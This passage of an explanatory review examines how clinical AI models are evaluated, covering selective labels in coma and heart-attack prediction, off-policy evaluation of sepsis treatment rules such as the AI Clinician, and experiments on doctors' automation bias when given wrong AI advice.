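| Trees, outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Trees, average expert estimate | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
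| Trees, unknown counted as failures | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The outcomes-only network and the strongly aligned one rank patients with known outcomes almost equally well. But for patients with unknown outcomes, the outcomes-only network's predictions differ from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the strongly aligned network.

The weight $\omega$ explains much of the difference. At $\omega=32$, the 342 patients with poor outcomes count as 10,944, so the weighted recovery rate is 6%, although 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered. If we ignore the second term, this weighting divides everyone's odds of recovery by 32, so a patient with a 90% chance of recovery gets a prediction of 22%. This doesn't change the AUC, but it worsens the Brier score. Predicting a 68% chance for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score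 of 0.218, far better than the strongly aligned network's 0.407.

It would be wrong to conclude that the outcomes-only network is the better one. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors continue support for 40, of whom 28 recover, and withdraw it from 60, to whom the experts give a 5% chance. If the experts are exactly right, 31 of the 100 would have recovered with continued support, so the correct estimate for this record is 31%. The two measures don't reward it:

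| Estimate | Brier score, the 40 | Gap from experts, the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 65 points |
| 31% (correct) | 0.36 | 26 points |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0 points |

An estimate of 70% has the best Brier score and an estimate of 5% agrees best with the experts, but both are badly wrong for the next patient who arrives with this record. A separate model for each group wouldn't help either, because when the patient arrives, the doctors haven't yet decided whether to withdraw support.

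A model with more information could separate the two groups better. Shen and colleagues deliberately gave their models only nine facts, mostly from early in the hospital stay, such as age, the initial heart rhythm and the response to pain. The experts had also seen brain scans and EEGs, which explains some of the gap between them and the models. More inputs would reduce the trade-off, but the developers would still have to decide how far to trust the experts.

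### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

In the table from Shen and colleagues, the tree model that counted every unknown outcome as a failure came closer to the experts (0.140) than the one trained on the experts' own average (0.164). The same was true of the two other kinds of model they compared this way. Most of the experts' individual ratings were in the two lowest bands, so a model can come close to the experts by predicting low chances for everyone. The strongly aligned network did roughly this, giving low chances even to patients whom every expert had put above 1%.

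Shen and colleagues also checked whether using the bottom or the middle of each band would change their comparison. The average gaps moved by at most a few percentage points, and the aligned models stayed far ahead of the outcomes-only ones. This supports the comparison, but a shift of one point can matter a great deal to a patient near the 1% threshold. The researchers also didn't retrain the models for this check, so it doesn't show how using different values would have changed the models themselves.

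Even a perfect match would show only that a model had reproduced the experts' beliefs. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes using those beliefs more selectively, by training a model on experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. In records from a child-abuse hotline, this helped the model find high-risk cases that the recorded outcome, removal of the child from home, did not capture. The method also offers a way to handle cases in which experts always make the decision that leaves the outcome unobserved.

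The method assumes that consistent experts are correct, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that these experts may share a mistaken belief or a bias. This is a serious objection for life support, because doctors agree most about the patients whose outcomes they never see.

### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Outside intensive care, researchers can sometimes follow the patients whose label is missing and see how badly a model fails. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* does this for acute coronary syndrome, using emergency department records from a US academic hospital. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by cardiac catheterisation, passing a tube into the heart's arteries. The researchers further trained three large ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass within ten days.

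Among catheterised patients, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then tested the models' scores against major cardiovascular events in the 30 days after 65,854 emergency visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events, so a hospital that sent home the low scorers would have done worse than one that chose at random.

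The two tests used different outcomes, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Thirty-day events are also an imperfect sign of missed disease, since some missed cases cause no event and some events have other causes. But a second experiment suggests that the choice of training label matters a great deal. The researchers trained models on patients in Chongqing whose coronary arteries had all been examined, then applied them to the same untested US patients. A model trained to recognise a fully blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. One trained to recognise unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

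The researchers also tried reweighting in a simulation where whether a patient was tested depended partly on a clinical sign missing from the model's input. The AUC among untested patients was 0.378 both without weights and with weights based only on the model's input. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the missing sign. This fits the coma results, where reweighting on recorded facts changed the share of patients at or below 1% only from 30.1% to 31.0%.

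### What an assistant could disclose

An assistant that prints "3%" for the comatose patient hides the choice its developers made. In the example with 1,000 patients, it could instead report:

- The estimate is 3% if the patients whose support doctors withdrew would have done as well as similar patients who stayed on support.
- It is 0.6% if none of them would have recovered.
- It falls below 1% only if their chance of recovery was less than a sixth of the others' chance.

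The last line is probably the most useful to a doctor because it expresses a statistical assumption as a question about patients. Rambachan and colleagues do something similar with a credit score at an Australian bank. They calculate how much hidden confounding it would take for an apparent difference in accuracy between income groups to disappear, so that people who know the business can judge whether that much is plausible.

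Developers shouldn't treat every possible method in such a range as equally reasonable, because the comparisons with Korea and Italy narrow the choice for some patients. For patients with two or more bad signs, counting those whose treatment was withdrawn as failures does little harm if the model predicts independence, but is less safe if it predicts waking. For patients with at most one bad sign, counting them as failures is plainly unreasonable, and a low estimate from a model that does so shouldn't be considered a serious alternative.

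Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that developers should train several comparably accurate models and tell users when the models conflict about a particular person. They treat retraining as an easy, general way to find such conflicts. For withdrawn patients, the set must include models that handle the missing outcomes differently, because retraining on the same labels would repeat the same assumption about those outcomes. Developers who compute a language model's training rewards from these labels must also choose how to handle the missing outcomes, even if the assistant never states a probability.

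Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they constructed the labels, why they chose that method, what it assumes, whether anyone has verified those assumptions, and which choices were arbitrary. They also suggest that an assistant could predict something with a known answer, such as how experts judged similar patients. Researchers can test a claim like "Two of three experts put patients like this at 1% or less" against the experts' ratings. The assistant would have to label the claim as expert opinion, because a doctor could easily mistake it for the patient's chance of recovery.

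## Judging sepsis treatment advice from past records

The reweighting that did little for the coma models is the one-decision case of off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a different treatment rule. One much-studied use is in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Many sepsis patients need intravenous fluids, and some also need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors adjust the doses many times over several days, and nobody knows which doses are best.

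### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling estimates a new rule's results from past patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule would have advised. These patients get extra weight, because they stand in for everyone else. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=1}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}.$$

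Here $\hat V$ is the estimated average outcome under the new rule, $N$ is the number of patients, and $R_n$ is the outcome of patient $n$, say 1 for survival and 0 for death. The weight $w_n$ is the product of $T_n$ fractions, one for each treatment decision made for the patient. At step $t$, $s_{n,t}$ is the patient's recorded condition and $a_{n,t}$ is the treatment the doctors gave. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new rule would choose that treatment for a patient in that condition, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. If the rule always recommends a single treatment, the top is 1 when the doctors gave it and 0 when they didn't, so one mismatch makes the weight 0 and the patient's outcome doesn't count toward the estimate.

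Suppose doctors match a new rule half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record follows the rule throughout is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000, so only about ten of 10,000 patient records can be used to estimate survival under the rule. Each of those ten has a weight of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If all ten patients survived, the formula gives a survival rate of $10\times 1{,}024/10{,}000$, or about 102%. Weighted importance sampling prevents estimates above 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. Its estimate here is the survival rate among the ten patients, although the method introduces some bias.

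If 80% of all 10,000 patients survived, and nine of the ten whose treatment followed the new rule throughout did, the rule seems to save ten more lives per hundred patients. One more death among those ten would lower its estimate to 80% and erase the advantage. Even with nine survivors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Narrowing it to about two points either way would take about 1,000 such patients, and therefore a million records. A rule closer to current practice is much easier to judge. If doctors match it 90% of the time at each step, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records follow it throughout.

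Uneven weights further reduce the information in the records. A dose that doctors choose only 5% of the time multiplies a patient's weight by 20. The usual measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If one patient in a group of ten has 20 times the weight of each of the others, the group's effective sample size is about two.

The patients whose treatment matched a rule's advice may also differ from the rest. Suppose 80 patients have mild sepsis, of whom 5% die, and 20 have severe sepsis, of whom half die. Overall mortality is 14%. A new rule copies the doctors in mild cases and recommends a treatment nobody has tried in severe ones. Weighted importance sampling then gives weight only to the mild cases and estimates the rule's mortality at 5%. The records contain no evidence about how patients with severe sepsis would fare under the rule.

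### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of choices with the highest total reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The developers sorted each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 conditions, and each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses into one of 25 options. They trained the system on records from a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US intensive care units.

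The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the test data, its choices had a median estimated value of 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to those it recommended. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the system's choices were reliably better, on average, than doctors' choices.

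A gap of 27.6 on a 200-point scale amounts to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, if we ignore a small discount for later outcomes. Only 16.4% of these patients died in hospital, so if the estimate were right, different doses of two common treatments would have prevented more than four in five of the deaths. That is hard to believe, especially since new drugs for sepsis had repeatedly failed to reduce mortality.

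The developers also excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn. The criteria were that a patient had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended and died within the next 24 hours. This exclusion was sensible because these patients' doctors were no longer aiming for survival, but it leaves some of the sickest patients out of the estimates.

### Why never treating looked best

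Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed from the published results that a rule of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that the developers built. This odd result probably arose because the only patients whose treatment matched this rule were well enough to need neither drug.

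Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed with this explanation but denied that it applied to their system, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply is only partly convincing, because although the AI Clinician is clearly not a rule of never treating, a rule can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still match the doctors mainly in short, uncomplicated stays.

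Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found this with a similar rule trained on the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment gave weight to only 167 patients. Again, never treating looked best under one of the weighted estimators.

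The AI Clinician's developers tried to use more of the data by scoring a softened rule that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining options. This gives every patient some weight, but with 24 other options, each mismatch makes the numerator of that weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would. Most of the weight therefore still goes to patients whose treatment matched the recommendations at nearly every step.

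The choice of estimator also matters. Gottesman and colleagues tried a model-based estimate, which simulates patients instead of reweighting real ones. It scored their rule at about 70, even though a score of 50 would mean that nobody died. Komorowski and colleagues defended their simulation by showing that it predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' treatment, where the true figure was 22.5%. That is a good check on the model for the doses patients received, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for other doses.

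The lower mortality among patients who got the recommended doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. The curve for their learned rule was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality at zero, but so were the curves for choosing doses at random and for never treating. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and because most of the recommended doses were small, the patients with large gaps were mostly those who were very ill.

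### Rare doses and unstable rules

Learned rules can go wrong where there is the least evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found that theirs recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher even though it had almost never been tried on them. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by excluding treatments with fewer than five recorded examples of a given change in the patient's condition. They reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 conditions, which leaves 237, almost a third, at 5% or less.

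Hidden confounding affects all these estimates, because the formula assumes that $s_{n,t}$ contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Jeter and colleagues argue that four-hour summaries are too coarse to meet this assumption. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers with a vasopressor within one four-hour period, the average can look normal, and the system may learn that patients with normal pressure benefit from vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in a sepsis simulator, where the true result of any rule can be calculated. Off-policy estimates made a learned rule look good, but it performed poorly when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the simulator.

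The learned rules are also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a rule, then repeated the procedure with different random starting points. The new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and agreement fell to 14% with 200 groups. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* reports that the choice of input features, time steps, reward and random seed can each significantly change a learned sepsis rule. A doctor who sees such a system's recommendation for a precise dose can't tell that another run on the same records might have produced a different one.

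One of the critics' arguments is weaker. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician with 5,366 patients, and reported a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was one hand-picked patient and a different model, trained only on people who had received both drugs. They were right that this case shows little about the original system. They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

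### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower decision of when to start vasopressin. Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure and usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, but no trial has settled when they should. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the learned rule either recommends starting vasopressin or doesn't. The reward combined survival to discharge with blood pressure, blood lactate, a score for organ failure and the norepinephrine dose.

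The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the second test group, the rule differed considerably from practice:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
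| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at that time (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 points of reward, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. A second analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients and found 19% lower odds of death in hospital when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). But among the 628 Californian test patients, the interval for the reward ran from −48 to 129, which is wide enough to suggest that a few patients received most of the weight.

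Testing in other hospitals makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of Californian records, but it doesn't remove hidden confounding, which can work the same way in every hospital. For instance, Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching their patients more closely. The records also lacked the source of the infection and the time it took to control it.

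The researchers measured how strong such a hidden factor would have to be with an E-value. For a common outcome such as death in this group, the standard calculation first converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio, $RR = 1/\sqrt{0.81}\approx 1.11$, and then gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} \approx 1.46 .$$

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole result if it were linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the formula gives about 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant. Close attention from an experienced team could plausibly have an effect of that size.

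The link with mortality was also no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Neither change has anything to do with how vasopressin works. But the researchers found no spurious associations in two checks designed to expose them, and a narrow yes-or-no decision suits this kind of analysis much better than a choice among 25 combinations of doses.

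Previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis showed no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study. Those trials didn't test this rule for timing, so they don't refute it, but they make a large benefit less likely. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah stresses that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. An assistant could reasonably use the study as a reason to consider vasopressin earlier, but it shouldn't tell a doctor that following the rule will cut a patient's odds of death by 19%.

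### From records to the bedside

The AI Clinician has moved towards prospective testing in Britain. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* outlines a plan that starts with "shadow mode", in which the system produces recommendations from current records but the doctors on duty don't see them. Veeva's trial directory entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the next stage, in which the system runs in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. These studies can reveal unsafe recommendations and technical failures, and are meant to prepare for trials of whether patients do better.

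HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that Kalimouttou and colleagues plan to put their vasopressin model into clinical use. The researchers themselves call for randomised trials first. In August 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used the same approach to derive rules for steroid doses, again from retrospective data in US intensive care databases.

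### What SAFER guarantees

An assistant can learn to predict what doctors would do next, rather than search for a better rule, and recommend the predicted treatment only when it is confident. Shen, Ye and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *SAFER*, a system that uses measurements and clinical notes to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The training label is the treatment the patient received, and it is classed as reliable if the patient survived. If the patient died, the label is classed as ambiguous, because the treatment may have been wrong, or right but not enough.

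One part of SAFER learns from all patients and another only from survivors. For a new patient, each gives a probability $p_\theta$ or $p_\phi$ to every treatment $l$, and the uncertainty score measures how far apart they are:

$$\kappa = \sum_{l} p_\theta(l)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(l)}{p_\phi(l)} .$$

The score is zero when the two parts agree completely. Further training then gives less weight to patients with high scores. This handles deaths more carefully than copying every treatment, but it relies too much on survivors' labels. Many patients survive a poorly chosen dose, and some would have survived with no treatment.

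SAFER filters out uncertain recommendations using conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's scores into statements with a controlled error rate. These methods compare each new case with a calibration set, a group of past cases kept out of training. The developers choose a limit $c$ for the uncertainty score and train a simple model to predict the score. Suppose the calibration set has 999 patients, 200 of whom have true scores at or above $c$. If only nine of those 200 have a lower predicted score than the new patient, the new patient's p-value is about $10/1{,}000$, or 0.01. A small p-value means that few patients with high uncertainty have a predicted score as low as the new patient's.

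The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method, then sets the cut-off for the p-values. With 100 new patients and an error limit $\alpha$ of 10%, it finds the largest rank $r$ at which the $r$th smallest p-value is at most $0.10\times r/100$, and selects the patients with the $r$ smallest p-values. If the p-value of 0.01 ranks twelfth, it is below the cut-off for that rank, 0.012, so at least twelve patients get a recommendation.

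The theorem guarantees that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the selected patients have a true uncertainty score of $c$ or more, provided that new patients come from the same population as the calibration set. It doesn't guarantee that the recommendations match the recorded treatment or benefit the patient. If SAFER makes 50 recommendations with $\alpha$ at 10%, on average at most five should have scores of $c$ or more, but all 50 could still be harmful. The guarantee is also less useful than it looks, because a hospital could calculate the true score directly from the patient's record and the two parts of the system, then drop every patient who scores $c$ or more.

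Shen, Ye and colleagues measured agreement separately, and only among survivors. In the older of two databases, SAFER's top three choices included the treatment the patient received in 85% of cases. One of the 25 options accounted for 61% of the labels, which makes a high rate of agreement easier to reach.

The paper reports a reduction in mortality of 0.39 in the older database and 0.46 in the newer one. It defines this as the difference between two mortality rates, but only 12% and 16% of the patients died, so the figures make sense only as relative reductions. They come from another model, which predicts each patient's chance of death with the recommended treatment and assumes no hidden confounding. The figures are therefore a forecast, without any guarantee, that SAFER would save lives.

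### Checks before an assistant recommends

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman and colleagues, asks whether the system has all the information that influenced doctors' decisions, how many patients really support the estimate, and whether the rule will behave as intended in practice. The sepsis studies suggest more specific tests. Before an assistant recommends a treatment on this kind of evidence, its developers should be able to show that:

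- Enough similar patients received each option. With fewer than 100 on either side, a single death moves that option's survival rate by more than a percentage point.
- The effective sample size is large, and the patients who carry the weight are about as ill, and stay about as long, as those the assistant will advise on.
- Plainly bad rules lose. If never treating or choosing at random scores as well as the doctors, the evaluation can't support any other rule either.
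- The recommendation stays the same when developers change the random seed, the length of the time steps or the details of the reward.
- The benefit survives a plausible amount of hidden confounding, which the bounds used for deferral can test.
- Clinicians have reviewed individual recommendations on current patients in shadow mode, including the cases where the system disagrees most with the doctors.

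If the advice passes all of these tests, the assistant could justifiably suggest a treatment within the range of what doctors already do, and say how many patients the suggestion is based on. A large departure from practice needs a randomised trial, because the records contain too few patients who were treated that way.

If a check fails for a particular patient, the assistant should defer to a doctor, but a septic patient can't wait indefinitely. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review of steroid treatment, recommends that any advice to delay treatment have an explicit time limit. The assistant should likewise state when someone needs to reassess the patient and what to check by then, such as blood pressure, lactate and whether the source of the infection is under control.

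## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong advice

When an assistant defers to a doctor, or suggests a treatment and leaves the choice open, the doctor has to catch its mistakes. Researchers can test how well doctors do this by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In some experiments doctors ignored most of the wrong advice, and in others most of the doctors followed it.

### A trial with planted errors

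Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for 22 of the physicians, and showed the other 22 the unaltered recommendations.

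The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for the next steps they proposed. Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group a physician was in. The preprint gives these results:

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
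|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups were offered the same advice in three of them. If the planted errors did harm only in the other three, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants did so. If the errors harmed only those participants, they lost an average of about 40 points per affected case.

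The course clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this against. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the errors were deliberate, so the result doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes on its own.

The effect in a hospital, though, would depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong instead of half, the same loss per error would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. Good advice might well add more than that, but the trial can't show whether it does because it had no group without access to GPT-4o.

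### Wrong advice from an AI, or just wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of false information from any source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may be misled too. Both groups received advice from the same model, so the researchers varied whether the advice was right but not its source.

To separate the two accounts, a trial needs a group that reads the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believes that an experienced colleague wrote them. If physicians do worse when they think the text came from ChatGPT, the difference is automation bias in the strict sense. If they do equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. Comparison with a group that gets no advice would instead measure how much harm the wrong advice does. The design also suits treatment decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023),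 in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, set out to compare information from human peers with information from AI.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run such a comparison for chest X-rays. They showed eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Two suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all eight suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

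Both kinds of doctor did much worse with wrong advice, and labelling the advice as AI or human made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it just as much. The estimates are imprecise, and the odds of a correct diagnosis could be up to about twice as high with advice labelled as human, so a modest automation bias remains possible.

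An AI label can also make doctors trust information less. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance of a urinary tract infection from a patient's symptoms. The physicians then saw a positive or negative result, chosen at random, either from the familiar dipstick test or from a hypothetical AI tool. Both had a sensitivity of 80% (the share of infected patients who test positive) and a specificity of 60% (the share of uninfected patients who test negative). By Bayes' rule, the result should change the odds of infection by a factor of

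$$\frac{0.80}{1-0.60}=2 \;\text{ if positive}, \qquad \frac{1-0.80}{0.60}=\frac13 \;\text{ if negative}.$$

A physician who started at 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result or to 25% after a negative one. On average, the physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool than to the dipstick, and about a third of them nearly ignored the tool. They gave too little weight to negative AI results in particular, and prescribed more antibiotics after those than after negative dipsticks. Some of this may be due to unfamiliarity with the tool rather than distrust of AI, because every Danish primary care physician has used dipsticks for years.

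This evidence favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's position on what to call the effect. There is little sign that doctors believe a statement more because a machine produced it. But the harm to the patient is the same either way, and a widely used assistant can repeat one mistake to every doctor who asks.

### Doctors who could see that the AI was wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice over time that an assistant's advice doesn't fit what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, the first with 105 doctors and the second with 118.

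Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did nothing for anyone. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

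| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the false labels look true, as in a self-fulfilling prediction. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 48% of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients also left only about three of the 30 untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug.

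That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment. A typical physician in it would have seen about 8 of 11 treated "barely sensitive" patients recover, and 13 of 19 untreated ones. These rates are nearly equal, but the average rating was 47 when it should have been zero. For the "highly sensitive" patients, the ratings in both experiments were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by that percentage alone, without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. If so, they overlooked the counterfactual outcome even when they had evidence about it on the screen.

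After all 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Their general attitudes to AI didn't significantly predict how closely they followed the labels. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among internet users, with labels that were not attributed to an AI. Here too, the source may matter less than the false information.

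Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a kinder reading of the results. Doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease or about whether anyone had validated the AI. Giving the drug mostly to the "highly sensitive" patients was sensible at first. The final ratings are harder to defend, because the doctors had seen the evidence by then. The physicians were also volunteers from an online survey platform who reported their own profession, and real patients have histories, other illnesses and more than two treatment options.

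The experiment nevertheless made it easier for doctors to learn from experience than it is in intensive care. They got a clear result within seconds and could try the other choice on the next patient, who was the same in every way that mattered. A doctor in intensive care waits days or months for an outcome, and every patient is different. After life support is withdrawn, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if treatment had continued, so a hospital shouldn't count on its doctors to discover from experience that an assistant is too pessimistic.

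### When doctors kept their own decision

Doctors were much better at resisting errors in a study of antibiotics. Many hospital patients who start on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets sooner than they do. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, gave 12 written cases to 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals and asked whether each patient was ready to switch. Clinicians had the usual information for every case, and for some cases they also saw an AI system's recommendation. Many decisions were the same with and without the system, and the clinicians could recognise and ignore incorrect advice.

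Where the system made a difference, it moved clinicians towards not switching (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, connects this with the culture of caution that clinicians described in interviews (*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, 2025). It also writes that the results challenge concerns about over-reliance and automation bias.

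That second conclusion is too strong. Only about 21 clinicians saw each case with the system and 21 without it, so a single case would show a significant difference only if the advice changed the decisions of roughly 30% of them. The clinicians could also still be influenced. They seem to have resisted advice that went against their inclination and followed advice that matched it, which offers no protection when both are wrong. Half of them denied that the system had changed their decisions, so asking doctors whether they feel influenced is a poor way to find out whether they were. The radiologists who rated the AI's advice lower but relied on it anyway are further evidence of this.

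The clinicians opened the AI's explanations in only 9% of the cases where they could. If an assistant's estimate of a comatose patient's chance of recovery depends on an assumption about patients whom doctors took off life support, the assistant has to state that assumption next to the estimate, because most doctors will never see it on a separate page.

### Earlier experiments with medical images

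Radiologists faced this problem before language models entered medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

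| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are the largest in this literature, but they probably overstate the harm. The researchers did not compare the results with readings made without the AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged by themselves.

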